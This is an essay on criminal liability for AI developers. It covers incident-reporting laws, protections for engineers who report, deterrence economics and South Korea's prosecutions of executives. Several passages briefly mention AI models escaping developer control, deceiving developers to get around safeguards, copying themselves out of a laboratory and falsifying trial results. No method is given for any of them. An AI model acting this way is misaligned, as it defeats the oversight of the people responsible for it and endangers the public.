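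None of this protects people who deceive the regulator. In the early 2000s American investigators compared the medical forms of pilots in northern California with records of disability benefits, and prosecutors charged dozens of pilots who had told one agency they were fit to fly and another that they were too ill to work. One of them, Stanmore Cooper, had hidden that he had HIV. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation and a $1,000 fine.

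Deceit is harder to prove inside a large company. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, killing 110 people, prosecutors charged the maintenance contractor SabreTech and some of its staff with offences including conspiracy and false statements. The jury convicted the company of mishandling dangerous cargo and failing to train its staff, but acquitted the two employees on trial. An appeals court later overturned all but the training conviction.

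The best-known recent case is that of Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. He dealt with the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots would need. Boeing wanted the FAA to require as little as possible, because simulator sessions would have made the plane more expensive for airlines.

After a simulator session in November 2016, Forkner told a colleague in a chat message that the automated system MCAS was working at much lower speeds than he had thought. He wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors accepted that he might have been mistaken until then, but argued that from that day he knew the truth and hid it, and that he later asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

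A grand jury indicted Mark Forkner, a former Boeing technical pilot, in October 2021. Nine months earlier, Boeing had settled its own case by admitting that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. The judge dismissed two of the charges against Forkner. In March 2022, after a trial of a few days, jurors took less than two hours to acquit him of the other four, each of which carried up to 20 years in prison.

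His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him how far they had expanded MCAS, that his message was about a badly behaved simulator, and that Boeing and the government needed a scapegoat. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody knows which argument persuaded them. But the case had weaknesses that an AI prosecution could easily share:

1. A mid-level employee knows only what colleagues tell him. To prove that Forkner hid the truth about MCAS, prosecutors first had to prove that he understood it.
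2. The charges did not quite fit. They were for wire fraud, so prosecutors had to show that he had schemed to cheat airlines out of money, although most of the evidence was about what he told the FAA.
3. Boeing's settlement did not bind him. The company had every reason to accept an account that blamed two pilots, and he had every reason to contest it.

The case also gives engineers a reason not to write down the problems they find. Forkner described one frankly in a message that became the most famous evidence against him, and an engineer at an AI developer who remembers this may phone a colleague instead. An offence of knowingly misleading a safety regulator would at least have matched what Forkner was accused of, and a rule protecting anyone who promptly corrected the record would have given him a reason to report the problem to the FAA.

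### What AI developers have to report

AI law has copied aviation's reporting duties without most of its protections. These are the main deadlines:

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority such as the police |
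| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 in some cases | The state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The same |

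California's definition covers a model that escapes its developer's control only if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A near miss that hurts nobody may not count, although most of the reports aviation collects are about near misses.

The state exempts companies' reports from its public records law, which avoids Denmark's mistake of 1997. But these laws require the company to report and give no immunity to the engineer who tells the company what happened.

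### Would prison have hurried OpenAI's report to Australia?

OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about a June 2026 breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. An executive facing prison might have reported it sooner.

The first difficulty is that no AI law in the table required the call. California and the EU each require reports to their own authorities, and New York's law was not yet in force. Australia's privacy law requires notice of serious data breaches, but mainly from the organisation that held the data. Longer sentences for breaking these rules would not have got the report to Australia any sooner.

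Suppose instead that Australian law had required AI developers to report within 72 hours any breach of a government system that they had reason to think involved their models, with prison for executives who failed to do so. The effect would depend on why the company was late.

If nobody at the company had noticed the breach, the threat could only have worked earlier, by leading executives to fund better monitoring. OpenAI's delay in identifying its own agents after the Hugging Face attack suggests that a frontier developer could fail to notice a breach.

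If staff had suspected something but were not sure, the threat of prison could have either sped up a report or delayed it. Executives who feared prison for reporting late would want to send something immediately, but those who feared prison for the breach itself would call a lawyer, who would probably advise saying nothing until the company knew exactly what it was admitting. The law would have to make executives fear punishment for late reporting more than punishment for the breach, for instance by accepting a two-line report and promising not to use it against the sender.

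A criminal penalty for silence would have been most likely to work if someone had known and decided to keep quiet. The conviction of Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, is an American precedent. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Sullivan arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025.

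Sullivan was convicted of covering up the breach, and nobody claimed he had caused it. But prosecutors could charge him with obstruction only because the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber's security. Without an open investigation, an AI executive who said nothing might not have committed a crime.

So the threat of prison would probably have sped up the Medicare report if the law had punished staying silent, and delayed it if the law had punished the breach itself. If the law punished both, the executive's lawyers would have to decide whether reporting or staying silent was the bigger risk.

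### Who can refuse to answer

Under the US Constitution, nobody can be forced to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. The Supreme Court decided in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that companies do not have this right, and Australia's High Court reached the same conclusion in a 1993 case against the oil company Caltex. English law does let companies claim it.

An American regulator can therefore order an AI developer to hand over its logs and emails, however damaging they are. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if the records incriminate the employee. But the regulator cannot make our engineer explain why the test was skipped if the answer could help convict them.

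The right to silence gives engineers limited protection, because a private employer can dismiss staff who refuse to talk to its investigators and can pass what the others say to prosecutors. The company's lawyers act for the company, so it can waive the confidentiality of those conversations without asking the engineer. An internal incident form that an engineer fills in honestly may become the main evidence against them at trial.

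Denmark can require air traffic controllers to report their own mistakes because its law bars prosecutors from using those reports against them. An AI law that required individual engineers to report themselves without similar protection would invite a constitutional challenge in the United States and evasion elsewhere.

### Protecting the report without protecting the lie

The simplest protection is to limit how prosecutors can use a report. If the engineer reports the skipped test within 72 hours, an AI law could bar anyone from using the report as evidence against them. Prosecutors could still use the computer logs, which exist regardless of the report. The engineer would lose the protection if they lied in the report or skipped the test intending to cause harm.

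Drafters would have to decide whether prosecutors could follow leads from the report. Broad protection reassures staff but can undermine a later prosecution. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress in 1987 under a promise that prosecutors would not use what he said. An appeals court set aside his convictions because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. A regulator could reduce the problem by saving and sealing the logs as soon as it learned of an incident, before anyone read the engineer's account.

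The Dutch rule lets prosecutors use a report against people other than its author. This makes sense when an engineer reports a manager who ordered a cover-up, but less so when one tired engineer reports another. Denmark handles the second case better, because when a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is also protected if they report it themselves. In a team of five engineers, each would know that the others might file first and that only their own report would protect them.

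Who receives the report also matters. A law could copy NASA's role by sending reports to a technical body with no power to fine anyone, but it would have to rely on legal protection more than on anonymity. NASA can make a pilot anonymous among 100,000 others. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a report about an agent that escaped during a cyber test would identify the company, and perhaps the team.

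The second part of the design is **a crime of concealment**. It could cover a person who knows about a reportable incident and:

- destroys or alters the records;
- orders somebody not to report it;
- gives the regulator an account they know is false;
- is the officer responsible for reporting and deliberately lets the deadline pass.

Our engineer would be guilty only if they had joined in the cover-up. The last item would need a clear list of reportable incidents. Otherwise, companies would protect themselves by reporting every odd output, and the regulator would receive more reports than it could handle.

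Research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry found that thorough documentation can significantly reduce a company's exposure to liability. Kierans and colleagues cite this research to dispute the advice, given by some lawyers, that keeping no record is safest. The finding is less reassuring for an individual whose name is on a single damaging memo, so a careful engineer also needs the limit on evidence.

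**Whistleblower protection** deals with incidents that the company does not want to report. American aviation workers have had it since 2000, and Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers' staff after the 737 MAX crashes. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

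California's whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but a product engineer who noticed that somebody had copied last year's test result might not. Companies can also silence staff by contract. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company, and it dropped the practice only after journalists reported it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan Senate bill introduced in 2025, would protect AI workers more broadly and make agreements that waive those rights unenforceable.

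If our engineer skips the test on a manager's orders, regrets it and goes to the regulator, a whistleblower law might save their job but would not stop prosecutors from charging them. HealthSouth's Weston Smith reported a fraud he had taken part in and went to prison. An AI law could let prosecutors promise immunity to the first person who reports a concealed incident, as American antitrust law does for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess. The manager who ordered the cover-up should not qualify, because otherwise the people with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to report first.

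## Whether the threat of prison changes conduct

Protecting people who report helps a regulator learn of a skipped test. Supporters of prison sentences expect the fear of prison to stop executives from skipping tests at all. Whether it would depends on what an executive stands to gain, how likely a conviction is and how severe the punishment would be. Economists have modelled the choice to break a rule in these terms for decades, but the evidence comes from drivers, factories and street crime, and nobody has yet tested whether the threat of prison deters AI developers.

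### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of deterrence in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of his article, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and money. In the simplest version, a person benefits from a violation when the gain is greater than the chance of punishment multiplied by the loss from being punished.

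Suppose the manager in charge of model releases has $10 million and would gain another $2 million in bonuses and shares by telling our engineer to skip a required test. If the chance of conviction is 5%, a fine would have to exceed $40 million for the manager to lose money on average, since 5% of $40 million is $2 million. But no court can collect more than the $12 million the manager would then have. A 5% chance of losing all of it costs the manager $600,000 on average, which leaves an expected profit of $1.4 million.

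A regulator could deter the manager by raising the chance of conviction to about 17%, when the threat of losing $12 million would be enough. Alternatively, the court could add a prison sentence. If the manager thinks a year in prison is as bad as losing $5 million, it would take between five and six years to make up the missing $28 million. Becker points out that people who could earn more outside prison lose more by being in it, so the same sentence should deter a highly paid executive more than a poorly paid one.

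How well a punishment deters people also depends on their attitude to risk. Experienced judges tend to think that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Becker showed that in his model this is true only of people who like taking risks. People who dislike risk would fear a rare but severe punishment more than a likely but mild one. Founders of AI companies have often risked their careers on ventures that were unlikely to succeed, so they may well enjoy risk more than the average factory manager, though this is a guess.

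### What prison adds to a company's own discipline

A company that has to pay for accidents already has a reason to make its staff careful, and it can dismiss them or withhold their pay. Polinsky and Shavell (1993) conclude in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* that the state should punish employees as well when the company's harshest penalty is too mild for the harm an employee could cause.

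In their example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. The chance of one is 4% if a worker is careless and 1% if the worker is careful, and being careful costs the worker $2,000 in effort. Care is well worth it, because it prevents $15,000 of expected harm. But the worker compares only what they would personally end up with, after subtracting the cost of the effort:

| What happens after an accident | Careful worker expects | Careless worker expects |
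|---|---|---|
| The company withholds the worker's pay | $30,000 | $31,030 |
| The company withholds the pay and the state fines the worker $100,000 | $30,000 | $28,000 |

The fine makes being careful the better choice for a worker who would otherwise do better by being careless. The company also benefits because it has fewer accidents to pay for, even though it must pay higher wages to workers who risk a fine.

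Prison becomes useful when even taking everything a worker owns would not be enough to deter carelessness. Polinsky and Shavell would use it only against people who took less care than the law required. Almost everyone would then take that much care, so the threat could work without sending many people to prison. If courts imprisoned staff after every accident, careful people would go to prison too, which would harm them greatly and cost taxpayers some money.

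The theory fits AI well in that a careless release could cause billions of dollars of damage, far more than any manager could pay. But Polinsky and Shavell assume that the company pays for all the harm and therefore wants careful staff. A frontier developer may want its head of releases to take the risk if the maximum fine is $1 million, or if the company would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everybody. If an early launch would bring in $100 million, the company could offer the manager a bonus big enough to make up for a 5% chance of prison. The threat of prison would therefore work much better if the company also faced a large penalty.

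### Why a longer sentence adds little

Most people worry less about something bad that will happen in 15 years than about the same thing happening next year. Suppose an executive discounts the future at 10% a year, so that a year in prison seems about 9% less bad for each year of delay. Doubling a sentence from 10 to 20 years then increases the expected punishment by only about 39%, while doubling the chance of conviction increases it by 100%.

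The table compares several threats, counting a 5% chance of 10 years in prison as 100:

| Threat | Weight to the executive |
|---|---|
| 10 years, 5% chance | 100 |
| 20 years, 5% chance | 139 |
| 1 year, 50% chance | 148 |
| 40 years, 5% chance | 159 |
| 10 years, 5% chance, starting five years sooner | 161 |
| 10 years, 10% chance | 200 |

A 50% chance of one year in prison is a bigger threat than a 5% chance of 20 years. The speed of punishment also matters more than its length. In 2007, a jury convicted David Geisen over his misleading 2001 letters about the Davis-Besse reactor. At this discount rate, a six-year wait reduces the threat of a sentence by more than 40%.

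These figures assume a 10% discount rate. A more patient executive who discounts at 3% would find 20 years about 74% worse than 10, which is still less than twice as bad. The calculation also treats every year in prison as equally bad. Polinsky and Shavell's *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* (1999) examines the alternatives. Longer sentences deter better if each extra year is worse than the last, and less well if most of the harm comes in the first year. Executives are probably harmed most by the first year, which ends their career and reputation.

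Legislators like long maximum sentences partly because they are cheap to enact, while raising the chance of conviction means paying for inspectors and investigators. Becker observed that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicted criminals severely but caught few of them, and suggested that this was because catching people was expensive.

### What studies of deterrence have found

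In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more consistently than the severity of the sentence. He discussed a study of young offenders in Florida, who face much harsher adult punishments from their 18th birthday. Their offending barely changed at that age, when it should have dropped suddenly if severity deterred them.

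The threat of a long sentence does have some effect, but California had to threaten decades in prison to reduce arrests. Its three-strikes law threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third felony. Police arrested them about 20% less often than similar people who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one.

Much of this research is about young men who commit street crimes and may not think far ahead. Executives have lawyers to help them anticipate legal consequences, so they might respond more to any kind of threat, but they would also notice if prosecutors never carried it out.

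When British police got the breathalyser in 1967, road casualties on weekend nights fell sharply. The sociologist H. Laurence Ross found that the effect then wore off, apparently because drivers learned how unlikely they were to be tested. An AI law that nobody enforced could likewise make developers much more cautious in its first year than in its third.

The best summary of research on deterring corporate crime is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a systematic review by Sally Simpson and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration. It pooled dozens of studies of laws, punishments, inspections and combinations of these. Most single measures had no statistically significant effect, while combinations reduced offending. Many of the studies were weak, though, and few tested prison for executives, so the review is much better evidence for combining measures than against prison.

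Publicity can also have a large effect. In 2009 America's workplace safety regulator began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared workplaces near employers fined just above the cutoff with workplaces near employers fined just below it, two groups that should otherwise have been nearly identical. He estimated that a press release reduced violations by 73% at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. The regulator would have needed about 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

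Johnson's result may not transfer to AI, because frontier developers are already in the news every day and one more bad headline may not matter much to them. But it shows that managers respond to what happens to others in their industry, even when the legal penalty stays the same.

### South Korea's experiment with prosecuting chief executives

South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act is the best recent test of whether threatening executives with prison improves safety. It took effect in January 2022 for workplaces with at least 50 workers and in January 2024 for those with 5 to 49. A lawyer quoted by The Asia Business Daily said that before the Act, courts punished only plant managers, while chief executives at headquarters neglected to invest in safety.

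After a death at work, prosecutors generally have to prove that:

1. the accused was the owner or the manager responsible for the whole business, usually the chief executive;
2. the accused failed in a duty that the Act gives to that person, such as setting up a safety system with enough staff and money;
3. this failure led to a breach of safety rules at the site;
4. the breach caused the death.

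An individual faces at least one year in prison or a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000). Judges can suspend the prison sentence, in which case the person stays free unless they offend again.

Prosecutors have used the law more each year, indicting 12 people in 2022 and 185 in 2025, according to Herald Business' *National Assembly Library publishes data report on serious industrial accidents* (2026). Courts sentenced 28 people in 2023 and 100 in 2025. But Korea Pro's *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) reports that of 39 executives and managers whose convictions became final in the first half of 2026, 36 received suspended sentences and one went straight to prison. If those sentences are typical, two or three of the 100 people sentenced in 2025 would have gone to prison, while South Korea has about 600 workplace deaths a year.

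The chief executives who did go to prison got fairly short terms:

| Company | Deaths | Outcome for the person at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Korea Steel | 1 | Chief executive: 1 year |
| Samkang S&C | 1 | Former chief executive: 2 years |
| A plastics manufacturer | 1 | Chief executive: 3 years |
| Aricell | 23 | Chief executive: 4 years |
| Sampyo | 3 | Group chairman: acquitted at his first trial |

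The chief executive of Korea Steel was the first head of a lead contractor sentenced to prison under the Act, according to The Asia Business Daily's *The CEO of Hankook Steel, First to Receive Prison Sentence*. A 1.2-ton heat shield had crushed a worker in his 60s. The Supreme Court of Korea (2023) dismissed the prosecutors' appeal. The Asia Business Daily reports that the Samkang case, in which a worker fell because safety equipment was missing, also became final in the Supreme Court.

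In the plastics case, the company argued that the Act did not yet cover its factory because fewer than 50 people worked there, but the Supreme Court of Korea (2026) rejected this. Korean Law Demystified's *Korean Supreme Court* (2026) explains that judges count headquarters and every site together if they operate as one business. An AI law with a size threshold would need a similar rule, or a developer could avoid the law by putting its riskiest training runs in a small subsidiary.

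Three people died when one of the Sampyo group's quarries collapsed two days after the Act took effect. According to The Asia Business Daily, the trial court accepted that the group's chairman sometimes attended briefings and gave instructions, but acquitted him because the chief executive was the person responsible. The controlling owner of an AI developer might escape liability in the same way by letting someone else be chief executive.

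### Aricell

On 24 June 2024, batteries exploded at Aricell's lithium battery factory in Hwaseong, killing 23 workers, most of them Chinese. The Korea Times' *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (2026) reports that 21 of the bodies were in a second-floor work area, where partitions and a temporary wall stood between the workers and the exit.

In September 2025 a district court sentenced the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, and his son, Park Joong-un, who ran the company's operations, to 15 years in prison each. This was the harshest punishment since the Act took effect, according to The Korea Herald's *Aricell CEO's sentence cut to 4 years in deadly fire case*. The father's lawyers argued that he was chief executive in name only, but the trial judges rejected this. In April 2026 an appeals court cut the sentences to four years for the father and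 seven for the son, and on 20 October 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the reduced sentences.

One of the appeals court's two main reasons was that it overturned some of the charges. The trial judges had found that the son broke a rule on emergency exits, but the appeal judges read the rule as requiring an exit for each building, not each floor. The ground floor had one, so he had not broken the rule. This also weakened the case against his father, because prosecutors had argued that the father's failure to set up a safety system led to the son's violation, which in turn led to the deaths.

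The victims' families plan to ask the Constitutional Court to cancel the ruling, according to HeadTopics' *아리셀 대표 징역 4년 확정에 유족들 재판소원 청구* (2026). They cite a 2021 Supreme Court decision about a shipyard crane collision that killed six workers, which held that a company could have a safety duty even if no rule spelled it out. Prosecutors of AI developers would face the same dispute whenever a developer followed the wording of a testing rule but ignored an obvious danger.

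The appeals court's other reason was that the defendants had reached compensation settlements with bereaved families. Such settlements help the families, but they mean that defendants can still get shorter sentences by paying, and an AI executive would have far more money to offer.

### Did fewer Korean workers die?

Deaths have fallen, but most of the fall came long after the Act took effect. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) gives these figures for the first nine months of each year:

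| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace deaths | 510 | 459 | 443 | 457 | 366 |

The official series starts in 2022, the year the Act took effect, so it has no earlier figures for comparison. But after the first year ended, the labour ministry published a comparison with 2021 for the larger workplaces the Act then covered. Deaths there had risen slightly, from 248 to 256.

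Smaller workplaces offer a better test, because the Act applied to them two years later. Herald Business reports that deaths there averaged 371 a year in the two years before it applied and 345 in the two years after, a fall of 7%. At workplaces with fewer than five workers, which are still exempt, deaths rose from 88 in 2024 to 116 in 2025. This pattern is consistent with the Act working, but also with the ministry inspecting the larger firms more or some employers shrinking to stay exempt, and the numbers are small enough that chance could matter.

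The large fall in 2026 is hard to credit to the threat of prison, which had existed for four years by then. The ministry attributes it to more inspections since the second half of 2025, particularly of smaller and riskier workplaces, according to The Korea Herald's *Workplace deaths hit record low in Q1, driven by small businesses* (2026). The ministry runs those inspections and so has an interest in crediting them, but the timing fits. The figures are also totals, not rates, so a fall in building work would reduce them even if no site became safer.

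Korea has done worse at preventing the rare disasters most relevant to AI. Deaths from falls dropped by more than a third in the first nine months of 2026, but manufacturing deaths rose by 11%. In March 2026, six months after the 15-year sentences in the Aricell case, a fire at a car parts factory in Daejeon killed 14 workers. One fire cannot prove that the sentences failed, since nobody knows how many other factories they made safer. But a fall in total workplace deaths would be weak evidence that a law had reduced the chance of a catastrophe.

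### Executives who expect to win

AI executives may be unusually hard to deter because they have so much to gain. Suppose a founder's shares would rise by $1 billion if the company launched before its main competitor. With a 5% chance of conviction, the punishment would have to seem as bad as losing $20 billion to deter the founder. Twenty years in prison might seem that bad, since the founder could enjoy little of the money there. But at that scale, the model's result depends almost entirely on how the founder feels about prison.

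Some executives also believe that they are safer than their competitors. A founder who expects a careless competitor to build the same system six months later may think that obeying the rule makes the world more dangerous. Trout describes a related problem, the **winner's curse**, in which the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. The threat of punishment after an accident will not worry executives who are sure there won't be one, but the threat of punishment for skipping the test might, because they know whether they skipped it.

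The threat of prison could also relieve some of the pressure to launch early. Suppose two developers each want another month for testing but fear that the other will launch first. If executives at both companies were likely to go to prison for launching early, each company could wait without falling behind. This works only for competitors that the same law can reach, and executives often bring up China for that reason.

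### When there might be no court left

The Sanders-Casar bill partly covers AI systems that could destroy or disempower humanity. A court could punish someone for such a disaster only if the court survived it. Someone who takes that risk is already risking their own life, so the threat of a trial afterwards adds no further deterrent.

Suppose an unsafe release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that leaves no working courts, a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident, and an 89% chance of doing no harm. If the law punishes only harm, and prosecutors win convictions after half of the smaller accidents, the manager faces a 5% chance of conviction. If the law punishes the unsafe release itself, and inspectors catch 30% of such releases, the chance is nearly 30%. Conviction is then about six times as likely, and it can come before anyone gets hurt.

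An opinion piece in Common Dreams disputes how much catastrophes matter here, arguing that smaller disasters, such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic lights or falsifying the results of a drug trial, are "millions or even billions of times more likely" than extinction. Courts would still exist after these smaller disasters to punish those responsible. The article gives no evidence for its numbers, but the point has some merit, because punishing smaller accidents might make developers more careful about everything. It would do much less to prevent catastrophes if they required different precautions. Better testing of a medical model, for example, would do little to stop an AI agent from copying itself out of a laboratory.

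### Moving the work abroad

A developer could respond to the threat of prison by leaving the country. Extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, so an executive who moved to a country without a similar AI law might be safe from extradition. Staff can move in a day, and a copy of a model's weights can be sent abroad even faster. Data centres are much harder to move, because they need enormous amounts of electricity and governments can block exports of the specialised chips they use.

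Control over access to its customers may be a country's best way to enforce its criminal law against people abroad. Changpeng Zhao, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. But in November 2023 he flew to Seattle and pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, as part of a settlement that kept his company in business. He served four months in prison. A foreign AI developer that wanted to sell to American companies might likewise have to accept American law.

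President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. A pardon usually comes too late to spare someone prison altogether, but executives with political friends may hope for an early one. If an AI executive thinks there is an even chance of a pardon before the sentence starts, the threat of prison is half as strong. A federal pardon does not cover state crimes, which is one argument for letting states prosecute as well.

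### Who would stay

The threat of prison might drive away careful people more than careless ones. Suppose a head of safety thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a court will wrongly convict them. Over ten years the risk is nearly 10%, and a careful person with other job offers might reasonably leave. Their replacement might worry less about prison, and perhaps less about safety too. No study has measured how many AI staff would leave, and their pay would persuade many to stay.

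Those who stay might become too cautious. Polinsky and Shavell warn that if courts sometimes convict careful people, staff will take more care than is worthwhile or avoid useful work altogether. For example, a developer might spend six extra months running tests that nobody requires on a model that catches dangerous drug doses in hospitals. Patients may die during the delay, but no prosecutor will charge anyone for it. Some excess caution is justified where a mistake could be catastrophic, but it may not be for an ordinary product.

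Clear rules would reduce both excessive testing and resignations. If the law specified five required tests, an engineer would have little reason to run 50 or to resign.

### The best case for prosecution

The strongest argument for prison is that nobody else can serve the sentence. By contrast, a company can usually pay an executive's legal costs and often their fines, and insurance covers many civil claims. A company can offer higher pay in advance to make up for the risk of prison, but that may not appeal much to people who already have more money than they could spend.

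Officials who prosecute price-fixing say the threat of prison matters a great deal to executives. American antitrust officials have described cartels that operated in Europe and Asia but stayed out of the United States because their members feared prison there. They also say that executives in plea negotiations offer to pay more money in return for less prison time, and never the reverse. Prosecutors have an interest in believing this, and undetected cartels cannot confirm it. Still, it is hard to see why else a cartel would avoid only the country where its members could go to prison.

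Common Dreams compares AI executives to drunk drivers. Courts can jail drunk drivers who have not hit anyone, because driving drunk makes a crash much more likely. The comparison supports punishing a reckless AI test before it causes harm. But the danger would be harder to prove with AI, because police can measure a driver's blood alcohol in minutes and no similar test exists for a model's danger.

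The threat can also give staff who already want to be careful a stronger argument. When the head of releases tells our engineer to skip the test, "we could both go to prison for that" is a better answer than "that's against our policy". The head of releases can say the same to the chief executive, and the chief executive can say it to investors.

Finally, very large training runs are few enough for inspectors to watch closely, unlike Korean workplaces. If inspectors checked every run, the chance of catching and convicting someone who started an illegal one might be closer to 50% than to 5%, and then even a one-year sentence would be a serious threat.
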